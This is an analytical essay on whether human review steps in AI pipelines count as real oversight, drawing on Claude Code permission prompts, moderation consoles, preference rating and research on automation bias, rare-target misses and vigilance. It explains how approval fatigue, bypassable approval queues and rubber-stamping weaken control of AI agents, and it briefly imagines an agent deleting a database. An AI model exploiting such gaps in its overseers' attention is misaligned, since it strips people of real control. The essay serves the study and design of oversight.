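# Routine Human Steps in Automated AI Pipelines and Whether They Count as Oversight

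## What do people do inside automated AI pipelines?

An automated AI pipeline is a series of steps in which software, including at least one machine-learning model, turns an input into a result. Many pipelines pause for a person to act. For example, a programmer approves a command that an AI agent is about to run, a moderator rules on a post that software has flagged, or a contract worker picks the better of two chatbot answers. Companies and regulators often present these human steps as oversight.

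Oversight means watching an automated system with the knowledge, power and will to notice its errors and change what happens. A review step is only a point in the pipeline where an item waits for a person's decision. That person may examine each item closely or rubber-stamp it, which means approving it without checking whether it is right. The person presses the same button either way, so the difference is hard to see from outside. Which one they do depends a good deal on what the screen shows them and what they can do about it.

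### A shell command

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses a language model to read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. Suppose the agent has changed some code and next proposes to run "npm test", which starts the project's automatic tests. In Manual mode, the user then sees a permission prompt, a message asking them to allow that one action before it runs. The sample prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a question asking whether to proceed.

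The user has four options. "Yes" runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again" runs it and saves a rule in the project's settings, so later sessions anywhere in the project run commands beginning with "npm test" without a prompt. A third option allows the command and switches to auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) reviews actions in place of the user. "No" blocks the command. If the user types a reason, the agent receives it and continues working; otherwise, it stops and waits.

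Two of the three ways to say yes therefore approve commands that nobody has seen yet. Even the plain "Yes" approves a script that the prompt doesn't show, because "npm test" runs whatever the project's configuration file lists under "test".

Users write many of the rules that decide when a prompt appears, but their organizations and Anthropic set others. Claude Code looks first for a rule that denies the action, then for one that requires a prompt, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match. An organization can distribute such rules to all its developers or impose settings that they cannot override. Anthropic also supplies a list of commands that only read files, which normally run without a prompt. Users are asked only about actions that these rules and defaults have not already allowed or denied.

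### A flagged post

At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, software removes most rule-breaking posts before anyone reports them. People review the cases where the sentiment is unclear, the language is complex or the meaning of an image depends on context. Software also ranks those cases by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

Meta's review tool is private, but anyone can inspect Coop, a comparable moderation console made by ROOST, a nonprofit that publishes free safety software. ROOST's *Manual Review & Enforcement* describes what a moderator sees in Coop. A user's report or one of the platform's automatic rules puts a post in a queue. The moderator opens the job and sees the post, the reason for the report, the number of reports, the account behind the post, other posts from the same account and the platform's policies.

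"Ignore" closes the job and leaves the post alone. "Move" sends the job to another queue. A separate button sends it to a queue for the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse, and widens the case from the post to all the media connected with the user. The platform can add other buttons, such as deleting the post or banning the account, and the moderator can also skip the job. After each decision, Coop automatically loads the next job, oldest first, and it never gives two moderators the same one. This helps moderators complete more jobs in a given time, but a second moderator will not ordinarily see the first one's mistakes. A platform that wants to find those mistakes has to look for them separately. Meta does this by auditing a sample of decisions, according to its *Helping reviewers make the right calls*.

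The moderator sets almost none of this up. Managers choose which posts go to which queue and which buttons to hide there. In ROOST's example, a first-pass queue has no option for permanent bans, so a moderator who is sure that an account should be banned can only pass the case on. Other staff turn the platform's policy into detailed instructions. To show why moderators need these, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) describes a video of poppies set to relaxing music, with a title that promises to explain how to make opium. Whether the video breaks the rules depends on how much weight the title carries, and TSPA's *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success* describes instructions that settle that in advance.

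### A pair of answers

A chatbot's answer can also go to a rater, someone a company pays to judge answers for use in training. Developers train a reward model on many such judgments to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 such judgments from the chip maker NVIDIA, along with the raters' instructions.

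The rater reads a conversation and two possible replies from different models, then picks one of seven options. Six range from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and the seventh rejects both replies as invalid. The rater also writes a justification of 10 to 50 words. Raters may search the web but may not use AI tools. They must flag and skip some tasks, including any request for medical, legal or financial advice.

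Nothing then happens to the answer itself, since no user is waiting for it. Three to five raters judge each pair independently. The researchers keep the three judgments that agree most, discard the pair if those three lie more than two points apart, and otherwise average them into one score. If four raters prefer the more fluent reply by two points, while a fifth notices that it contains a false claim and strongly prefers the other, the procedure drops the fifth judgment. If there are only three raters and one notices the claim, the disagreement removes the pair from the data. The false claim doesn't count against the reply in either case. The filter is sensible because a stray judgment often comes from carelessness or personal taste, but it can't distinguish those judgments from that of a rater who was the only one paying attention.

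NVIDIA wrote the guidelines, and two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the more than 6,400 raters. Other projects use different rating forms. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle and made the written explanation optional. The client also decides whether raters may say "I cannot judge this." Google used to instruct outside raters of its Gemini model to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, Android Authority reported.

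### Four jobs behind one click

The people in these pipelines produce data, check outputs, authorize actions and put their names on decisions. One person may do all four jobs, but the jobs have different demands.

Producing data means supplying a judgment that software will store and learn from. Checking an output means comparing it with something outside it, such as a policy, the facts or the user's intention, and being prepared to find it wrong. Authorizing an action means using one's power to let it go ahead, and that power usually comes with a position. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a system for AI agents inside companies that looks up the approver by role, such as a manager in the right reporting line for a payment or a designated officer for a compliance question. The manager's approval is valid because of their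 position, even if they haven't read the invoice.

When a person's name is on a decision, others can hold that person responsible for it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". AIhub explains that the person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the energy of a crash. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles, including "friction", where the person is there to slow the process down, and the "warm body", where the person is there to preserve a human job.

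A person often does several of these jobs with one click. Meta trains its software on every decision its reviewers make, so a moderator who removes a post also labels a training example. The screen's design can separate these jobs. In what TSPA calls a "decision first" layout, the moderator chooses the penalty. In an "information first" layout, the moderator only records what the post contains, such as a claim about a false cure, and the software determines the penalty from those labels. The second layout can be more precise, though slower, and the person who looked at the post no longer authorizes the penalty.

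Three of the four jobs get done even if the person pays no attention. A careless "Yes" still authorizes the command and makes the user answerable for it, and a careless rating still enters the data set unless a filter removes it. The fourth job, checking, happens before the click, so a person can click without doing it, and the click doesn't show whether they checked.

The jobs people do also change as companies automate more. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI already did half of the company's content review. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reserves other work for people, who write the policies, train and test the models, and make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. The company can truthfully say that humans are involved in both appeals and model testing, although an appeal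 decision concerns one user and a test may affect millions of later decisions.

### "Human in the loop"

These arrangements are all commonly called "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the image of a loop to the remote control of machines, where information comes in from sensors and instructions go back to motors, forming a loop that can include a person. Most decision systems have no such return path. The paper advises readers who see the phrase to ask whether the person takes part while the system is learning or while it is making decisions, and what effect the person has. Raters take part in the learning stage, and the paper points out that loops of that kind are not designed to provide oversight.

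Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose reserving the phrase for someone who acts as a gate, meaning that the process produces no output without that person's contribution. Someone who can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself is a switch, or a "human on the loop". A person who answers a permission prompt is a gate. A moderator is a gate for a flagged post's publication if the platform hides the post until someone has looked at it, and a switch if the post stays up in the meantime. A person in either position may still pay no attention, and Baum and Laux say that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, does not become an overseer.

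### Counting what a reviewer stops

Suppose that 100 items reach a reviewer, that 10 of them are wrong or dangerous, and that the reviewer stops 15.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or dangerous | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Correct or harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All items | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of items reaching the reviewer that are in fact wrong or dangerous, here 10 percent. The hit rate is the share of those wrong or dangerous items that the reviewer stops: 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct or harmless items that the reviewer wrongly stops or changes: 9 out of 90, or 10 percent. The override rate is the share of all items on which the reviewer departs from the system's output, 15 percent. The override rate follows from the other three:

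override rate = (base rate × hit rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate) = (0.10 × 0.60) + (0.90 × 0.10) = 0.15

An organization can calculate the override rate from its logs alone, but calculating any of the other measures requires knowing which items were wrong. This makes the override rate popular but rather uninformative. A reviewer who stopped 15 items at random would have the same override rate and would catch, on average, 1.5 of the 10 wrong ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, an override rate of about 7 percent. Without the base rate, nobody can tell whether users refuse too few prompts or too many.

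What counts as an override also varies by task. When an agent proposes a command, the person overrides it by choosing "No". When a classifier flags a post as a violation, the reviewer overrides it by choosing "Ignore", which is the correct choice if the post is harmless. A rater who compares two answers has nothing to override unless the screen shows a pre-label, a label that a model suggests before the rater decides.

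If a program that accepts whatever the system proposes replaced the reviewer of the 100 items, all 10 wrong items would go through instead of 4, and the 9 good items that the reviewer held up would go through too. If the reviewer would have approved all 100 anyway, the replacement would not change which items go through.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use a related idea in a mathematical model of a computation that sends questions to a human. They call a question "real" only if the human's answer can lead to different outputs, and they do not count the power to halt the process. A comparison with an automatic yes has to count that power, because the purpose of asking about a dangerous shell command is to let the user stop it. The comparison also has to consider whether users ever press "No", since being able to press it changes the outcome only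 if they sometimes do.

Comparing a person with a program that always says yes requires enough items for some to be wrong, because on a faultless batch even the most careful reader gives the same results as the program. The comparison also needs a definite outcome. Replacing a rater with a program that always preferred Response 1 would ruin the reward model, so the rater matters a great deal to the next chatbot, but the change would not affect any answer the current chatbot gives its users. For the programmer, the moderator and the rater, the question is therefore whether the specified outcome would differ if an automatic yes replaced the person.

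## What must be true of a person's step for it to count as oversight?

A person can change outcomes without overseeing anything. Someone who stops items at random gets different results than automatic approval would, but doesn't know which items are wrong.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it and they are able to carry out that action, know about both the risk and the action, and want to prevent the harm. Sterz and colleagues therefore list four things that an overseer must have to be effective, and that together are enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

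### The four conditions

In oversight, causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the risk. Someone who can only watch doesn't have it, and neither does someone whose controls are what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a routine failure of this kind in an approval queue that Jarmak had built to hold some of an AI agent's actions until a person approved them. Missing components let scripts bypass the queue. The software also failed to validate the commands it built, so the command that ran could differ from the one the person had approved.

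Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide well. The person needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do, though this knowledge need not be complete. A user does not know enough if, for example, an agent shows them only a general plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command.

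Self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Sleep deprivation can take it away, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. They consider this oversight ineffective, even though the person has done nothing unusual. A moderator who has read several hundred posts and can no longer take in the next one is in a similar position.

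A person has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions fails this condition, but most failures are more ordinary. If a company requires a written report after every override, a reviewer who can't think of a good explanation may let a suspicious output stand. Permission prompts have a built-in conflict of interest, because the person who must be ready to stop the agent also wants the job finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that such prompts blur the distinction between user and overseer.

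Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because they think it helps a person meet the other conditions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software testing, makes competence a separate and stricter requirement, under which the reviewer must be able to do the task without the machine. That seems too strict for some work, since people can often recognize a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one.

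Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, and they summarize their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." On this view, a reviewer whose "reject" button does nothing is not morally responsible for the harm that follows, even if the reviewer's name is on the approval. A reviewer who has the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent the harm but doesn't care is morally responsible for it, but is still useless as an overseer. Legal responsibility may differ, and whether the law accepts a person's involvement as real is a separate question.

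Jarmak notes that the account lacks empirical validation. Sterz and colleagues concede that it works better for judging whether oversight is effective than for deciding whether something is oversight at all. But oversight itself requires knowledge, power and will, so a person who plainly fails one of the conditions is not overseeing, and the same test can be used for both questions.

### Noticing and acting

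Someone who generally meets the conditions for oversight may still miss a particular error. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring (observing a system's behavior against some standard) and intervention (acting when the system falls short). Interventions range from correcting one output to retraining the model.

The paper treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer picks up cues until there is enough evidence to act. This can break down if any of three preconditions is missing. When an agent asks permission to delete a folder, for example, the folder's name has to appear on the screen (information availability), the user has to notice it (detection), and the user has to realize that the folder holds the only copy of last year's invoices (interpretation).

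To intervene, a user must have the authority, skill and willingness to refuse. Refusing must also be feasible at that moment, with consequences the user can accept. A user who knows that answering "No" will ruin an overnight job due in the morning can still refuse, but only by accepting that loss.

Monitoring corresponds roughly to epistemic access, and intervention to causal power. The finer division helps identify what to fix. If the folder's name is missing, the screen needs to change. If users overlook the name, they may need a clearer layout or fewer prompts. If they misjudge its importance, they need training or more context. The user clicks "Yes" in all three cases, so a designer cannot tell from the click log which repair to make.

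Gaube and colleagues also require oversight to be deliberate, meaning that an organization assigns it to particular people, trains them and gives them a place in its structure. One person can be both user and overseer, but spotting an error by chance while doing other work does not count as the organization's oversight.

### Three invented workers

A moderator might see one comment at a time, with buttons to keep or delete it. Deletion takes effect at once, so the moderator has causal power. But if the comment reads "I'm going to destroy you tonight" and the screen leaves out the rest of the thread, the moderator can't tell, even by reading carefully, that two friends are arranging a game of chess. The same moderator can still recognize an advertisement for stolen credit cards, which breaks the rules in any context. The step is therefore a real check on posts that can be judged alone, but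 the moderator has to guess about posts that depend on context. A button that sent the comment to a colleague who could see the thread would help a good deal, because the moderator could use it on noticing that context was missing.

An annotator compares pairs of chatbot answers and can see everything relevant, including the full conversation and the guidelines, which tell raters to prefer answers that cite sources. After a few dozen pairs, she discovers that one model invents its sources and that raters who follow the guidelines reward it for doing so. The rating form has no place to report this. If she follows the guidelines, she helps to train a chatbot that makes up references. If she doesn't, her rating will disagree with everyone else's, and a filter like the one in NVIDIA's project may drop it. She has causal power over a label but not over the guidelines, so whether she counts as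 an overseer depends on the risk. She can prevent a careless label but do almost nothing about a badly trained model.

The third worker is a developer who has administrator rights, can see all the code on his screen, and strongly wants to avoid breaking the company's database. By the time the agent shows him its ninetieth permission prompt of the day, he is so exhausted that he reads the command without taking it in. He has lost self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense, and also epistemic access, because he learns nothing from words he can't absorb. If he had been rested and simply hadn't bothered to read the command, he would have lacked fitting intentions instead. On their account, the rested developer is responsible for any resulting damage and the exhausted one, strictly speaking, is not. One might still blame the exhausted developer for carrying on, or his employer for arranging the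 work that way.

A log would list all three as human review. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look human-supervised but in which the reviewer "lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment." The causes they list include too little time, evidence, expertise or authority. The exhausted developer fits this description, and so does the moderator when judging threats. The annotator's judgment is sound, but she lacks the authority to affect the outcome. A rested developer who doesn't bother to read has the capacity but doesn't use it, so the definition doesn't strictly cover him, though the database is no safer. The paper is a perspective piece and gives no estimate of how common fictional oversight is.

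### What routine steps achieve anyway

Many routine reviewers fall short of the four conditions, and yet there is a good case for counting what they do.

Some errors are obvious enough for a hurried person to catch. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and, if they did not answer an automated questionnaire, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later put the system's error rate at 93 percent. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, 44 percent were wrong. The comparison is rough because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and a process whose accusations are wrong 44 percent of the time is hardly a safeguard, but the gap is large.

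Better evidence comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of call workers who used a computed risk score to help decide which child-welfare reports to accept for further action. Some of the scores were wrong because of a calculation error, and workers were more likely to override a score that was badly miscalculated. They were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. For scores that were too high, a clear effect appeared only among the highest scores. The workers seem to have corrected the errors by drawing on the call itself or on administrative records, which gave them epistemic access that did not depend on the score. A reviewer who sees only the machine's output could not have done the same.

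Routine human steps also slow a process down. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a regulator who requires a person to approve each trade in order to curb high-frequency trading. This works even if the person approves every trade without thinking, because the speed itself is the danger. Since the delay doesn't depend on the person's judgment, it isn't oversight by that person, and a timer could do the same job more cheaply. Where speed is not the danger, a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to check what the system is doing.

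The record each step leaves also matters. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million medication warnings that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode. In 37.7 percent of cases, staff chose no reason. The most common choice, at 43.3 percent, was "physician approved override", which explains very little. Staff typed a reason less than 0.5 percent of the time, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

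A much smaller record can be more useful. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* looked at an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it on 59.6 percent of the 1,243 occasions it appeared. They left only 98 comments, but anyone responsible for the alert could learn something from them. Some clinicians disagreed with the recommendation, some said the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, some complained that the alert disrupted their work, and some left the matter to another doctor.

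### Can an organization oversee through its reviewers?

A more ambitious argument is that an organization can exercise oversight even when no individual reviewer does. Suppose a classifier that looks for drug sales begins to flag posts about gardening. Forty moderators each press "Ignore" on a few of these posts and think no more about it. An analyst who counts their decisions notices how often they reject gardening flags and has the classifier retrained. No moderator knew the classifier was faulty or could have fixed it, but the organization did both by combining their decisions.

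Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as distributed across layers. People in a "real-time" layer deal with single outputs, those in a "systemic" layer watch the system's behavior over many cases and redesign or retrain it, and those in a "compliance" layer enforce laws and contracts. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, similarly separates the reviewer of each output from the supervisor of aggregate behavior. Sterz and colleagues leave group responsibility out of their definition for simplicity but say it could be added.

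The argument works only if the moderators are looking at the posts. The formula for the override rate shows why, once rearranged:

override rate = false-alarm rate + base rate × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose that 40 percent of the gardening flags are wrong, compared with 5 percent of the other flags, and that moderators cancel 60 percent of wrong flags and 10 percent of correct ones. They will then cancel 30 percent of the gardening flags and 12.5 percent of the rest. The analyst can see this difference even though the moderators miss four in ten wrong flags. If the moderators press "Ignore" at random, they cancel wrong and correct flags at the same rate, so the gardening flags no longer stand out. The same happens if they uphold every flag. Pooling decisions can therefore make up for mediocre reviewing, but only if the moderators are still examining the posts.

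Pooling ratings also cannot recover knowledge that reviewers had no way to express. If every annotator follows the guideline that rewards invented sources, their ratings will agree and the analyst will see no problem in the data. The annotator needed a way to report the problem, and Gaube and colleagues' framework provides one by letting people in one layer flag concerns to people in another.

Whether the step counts as oversight then depends on who reads the pattern and whether that person can act on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes hospital work of this kind. One alert told doctors to verify the medicines a new patient took at home, but it went off when doctors opened the task before the pharmacists had finished their part. Another fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. A doctor who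 dismissed either alert might have been annoyed by it without knowing why it had appeared. To fix the alerts, someone had to find the cause by looking at their design across many cases, and someone with authority over the software had to correct it.

An organization can have many reviewers but nobody who both reads their decisions and can get the system changed. It may have a dashboard that nobody is assigned to read, or an analyst who can't persuade the engineers to change the model. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. Kasneci and Kasneci ask whether the institution has kept a real capacity to slow, challenge and, when necessary, stop the system. If it has, the moderators' clicks are evidence that the organization uses to oversee the classifier, but if nobody uses them, each click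 only decides one post.

Even a well-run arrangement mainly protects later cases, because the analyst needs days or weeks of decisions to see a pattern. That delay is acceptable for gardening posts, which the platform can restore, but a pattern found later doesn't help the developer whose agent has already deleted the database.

### How much is enough?

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They count oversight as effective if it is effective enough for its context, and they leave open how much is enough. The overseer of a factory robot might need a stop button within reach, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report problems to the supplier. Causal power is the closest of the four conditions to a yes-or-no matter, because a disconnected button gives the overseer no power. But it also varies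 by degree, since a working button that is available for only a split second gives very little.

Epistemic access varies more. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that general-purpose AI makes it almost impossible, because the system takes over the analysis and a person can verify the result only by repeating the work. This is true of some tasks. An officer who wants to know whether an AI summary of a case file has left out a witness has to read the file. It is less true of programming, where, as Jarmak explains, a compiler can catch some errors and tests can expose others with little effort from the reviewer. A passing test covers only the behavior it tested, but checking a program often takes much less work than writing it.

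Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet, because reviewing more information takes more attention. The user who approves only a plan sees too little, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that an operator who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests, and gave them 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer where they expected the AI to be weak. They also liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is probably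 not the best way to find errors.

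## Why do reviewers approve things they have not examined?

The experts who graded tests at under 15 seconds an answer were trying to check them, but other reviewers stop trying, or look at an error without noticing it. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the Second World War, mostly in radar operators, pilots, baggage screeners and radiologists. Some causes lie in how human attention works, and others in performance targets, badly designed screens and lack of time.

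### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation and look less hard for evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* defines two kinds of error it can lead to, in a discussion of hiring software. A moderator makes an omission error by missing a threat because the software highlighted only a suspicious link in the same post, and a commission error by following the software's advice to delete a harmless post.

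Dratsch and colleagues ran the clearest experiment, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent, and very experienced ones from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so a hospital that tested its staff only on those cases would have seen little effect of experience.

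The product didn't exist, and its suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the exact figures may not carry over to practice. Clinicians in another study did better. *Black Box Warning* reports that they accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and that 10 percent led to unnecessary drugs. The child-welfare workers also overrode miscalculated risk scores. The problem persists with newer systems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. Annotators who start from a model's pre-label can drift toward it in the same way.

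A more accurate system can make the bias worse, as *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out. A reviewer who accepts everything from a system that is right 99 times in 100 will also be right 99 times in 100, without doing any work. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over. A second person doesn't necessarily help. In a flight simulation described in *Check the box!*, crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone.

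### Missing what is rare

An accurate system also makes errors rare, and people tend to miss rare things even when no machine is advising them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* recounts a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which people searched images somewhat like those baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They could look for as long as they liked, but after many empty images they gave up sooner.

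*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they wanted considerably more evidence before reporting one. This threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a pattern that can arise when journals favor striking results. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

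The shift was larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Reviewers seldom get this feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate how much rarity affects them. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes do the opposite and broaden a category as its members become rarer. For example, a moderator who sees fewer threats might begin to count rude remarks as threats. Researchers have not reliably found this broadening in visual search.

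In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether rarity matters in real work by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3 percent of cases to about 1 percent. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added cases in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 percent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The comparison is imperfect because the two settings differed in more than the share of cases with cancer. But lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since one would expect radiologists to try harder with apparently real patients.

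How often each kind of target appears also affects whether people catch it. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Programmers might likewise miss a kind of dangerous command they have never seen, even if they catch the kinds they see every week.

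A reviewer's hit rate therefore depends partly on how common errors are, and it may fall as the system improves. Suppose the 2005 miss rates applied to a queue of 10,000 items. If 10 percent were wrong, the reviewers would miss 160 of 1,000 errors. If the company improved the system until only 1 percent were wrong, they would miss 30 of 100. Fewer errors would get through, but the reviewers would be almost twice as likely to miss each remaining error.

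### Clicking out of habit

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that people often see the target but have already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of other objects. Half could reverse an answer by pressing a key during the next trial.

| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
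|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 8 percent | 4 percent |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 19 percent | 10 percent |
| 2 percent | 31 percent | 27 percent | 10 percent |

The last two columns describe the group with the correction key. Its members missed rare tools about as often as everyone else in their first answers, but they caught many of their mistakes a moment later. Answers took less than three seconds on average, and answering "no tool" had become a reflex.

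Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity would cause many misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. The later hospital study suggests that it does, so hasty keypresses can't be the whole explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and point to another cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Still, permission prompts are closer to Fleck and Mitroff's task than to radiology, since a user can answer one in a second or two. A key for correcting a hasty approval would help little if the command had already deleted a folder.

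Such reflexes are one form of habituation, in which people respond less and less to a warning that keeps appearing without consequence. An agent's prompts look alike, appear in the same place and usually have the same correct answer. The hospital staff who typed "CCCC" as their reason for overriding a medication warning probably no longer saw the box as a question they needed to answer.

The evidence about AI agents is weaker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. In support, it cites sources including Anthropic's account of its own product, a reference site on coding patterns and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising unmanned vehicles. A high approval rate alone doesn't show habituation. To show that, researchers would need to present equally dangerous commands early and late in a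 series of approval prompts and see whether users stopped fewer of the late ones.

### Losing attention over a shift

Wartime radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. In 1948, Mackworth published laboratory studies in which air force observers spent two hours watching a clock hand that occasionally jumped two positions instead of one. They too began to miss more signals after half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that giving the observers a break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but that urging them to pay attention had no effect.

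Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although its cause remains uncertain. In 1963, one study concluded that observers become more reluctant to report a signal, while another concluded that they become less able to recognize one. Klein and Feltmate note a simpler possibility, that people stop looking at the display for a while, which would be hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two effects.

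Studies of people doing their real jobs have given weaker results. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four such studies among 608. One study of radar operators found a decline and another did not. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. Cancer detection by radiologists in Norway fell by about 5 percent over the first 100 cases.

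Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analyzed mammograms from more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts. The experts found cancers at the same rate throughout runs of up to 200 cases. Over a run, their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7 percent to 3.2 percent, which mostly spared healthy women an unnecessary appointment. So a reviewer who speeds up is not necessarily checking less well.

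Several things may have protected these experts. The image stayed on the screen until they decided, whereas Mackworth's signal vanished in a moment. They chose their own pace and breaks, and they presumably cared about finding cancer. A post in a moderation queue also stays on the screen until the moderator decides, but a moderator with a quota has much less control over the pace, so the English result may not apply to moderation.

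### Targets, penalties and missing buttons

If one item in 100 is wrong and each item takes 90 seconds to examine properly, even a perfect reviewer finds only one error every two and a half hours. Someone who approves all 100 without examining them can finish in minutes. A manager who counts only completed items will think the second reviewer is better.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. One would normally expect examiners to improve with experience, so the shorter time is a plausible cause.

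*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software development at a company with a mandate to double output. Over time, each reviewer approved more code changes without comment, while the number of reviews with a written comment stayed fairly flat. Silent approval doesn't prove that a reviewer skipped the code, because good code may need no comment.

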